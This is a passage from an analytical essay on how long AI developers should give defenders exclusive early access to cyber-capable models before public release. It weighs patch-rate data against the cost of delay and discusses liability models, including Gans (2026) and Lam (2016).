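In the table, a longer window always raises the chance of success, so finding the best length requires also counting the harm of delay, as the model of Landolt and colleagues does. Suppose a developer thinks that making the public wait another week is as bad as losing one percentage point of the chance of success. If patches are ready on day 60 and there are no leaks, the best window is then about 149 days. Another week adds almost four points to the chance of success at day 90, but less than one by day 168.

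If each week of delay subtracts two points, the best window is about 118 days, which is barely better than immediate release. If the penalty is slightly higher, the best choice is no window at all. A window of a few weeks is never best, because the first 60 days incur the full penalty for delay without protecting anybody.

This jump depends on every fix taking the same 60 days. In practice, developers patch some flaws within days, and a short window would protect users who install those patches quickly. A window of a few weeks is therefore easier to justify for a browser that updates itself than for software whose fixes take months. Output-only access also makes delay less harmful, since more people can benefit from the model before its public release.

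### Organisations that never finish

The percentages in the table are too high for organisations as a whole, because the formula has no long tail. With a constant rate and a median of 43 days, only 0.3% of organisations would still be unpatched after a year. The 43-day median also leaves out the 74% of KEV flaws that organisations didn't fully patch. If those count as failures, the chance of success with a 60-day fix time drops from 43% to about 11% for a 168-day window, and from 23% to about 6% for a 90-day window. With an unlimited window, the chance would still be only about 12%.

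That is the chance for a whole organisation, and the chance for a single machine is higher. If machines followed the curve in Qualys's latest data, starting on the day the patch came out, about 41% would have the patch in time with a 90-day window and about 48% with a 168-day window. The longer window adds only seven percentage points because most of the machines still unpatched on day 90 will also be unpatched on day 168.

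A 168-day window therefore achieves little against an attacker who needs only one forgotten server, and much more against a worm.

### Liability and the use of the time

These calculations treat the defender's speed as fixed, but defenders can choose how much effort to make. A bank with six months of exclusive access may still put off repairs if its customers or insurers would bear most of the loss from an attack. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how to combine an access window with liability, meaning how much of the harm the bank has to pay for.

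In this model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. The early-access window gives the bank time to search alone, and liability determines how hard it searches.

Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even with a window. Paying for all of it gives the bank the strongest reason to prevent harm, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to search for them faster. The bank's extra spending then prevents less harm than it would against an attacker who didn't react, and it can cost more than the harm it prevents.

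During the window, the attacker does not have the model and cannot respond in this way. A longer window therefore justifies equal or higher liability, and a long enough one justifies full liability. But if the public loses a lot when wider access is delayed, a shorter window with partial liability can be better. The more valuable the model is to the public, the stronger the case for shortening the window and reducing liability together.

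Gans also finds that when both sides have better search tools, staged access is worthwhile in more situations, but the best window isn't necessarily longer. A stronger model therefore may not need a longer window than the last one. Landolt and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this, since their median window for Mythos Preview was about half as long as the one for o4-mini.

The policy results apply when the bank starts with few flaws. They may not hold for old systems that nobody has searched before, since Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in widely used software. In the model, the bank can also repair any flaw it finds, whereas a real bank relies on suppliers and volunteers for some fixes. Making a real bank pay for the damage from an attack gives it a reason to install patches and press its suppliers, but doesn't make the volunteers work faster.

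An older model supports partial liability for a different reason. Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, finds that a software provider liable for all damage spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Partial liability works better if the provider must also meet a minimum security standard. An AI developer can't set liability law, but it can set a similar standard for the organisations it admits, for example by requiring them to fix or block serious flaws in their own products by an agreed date to keep their access.
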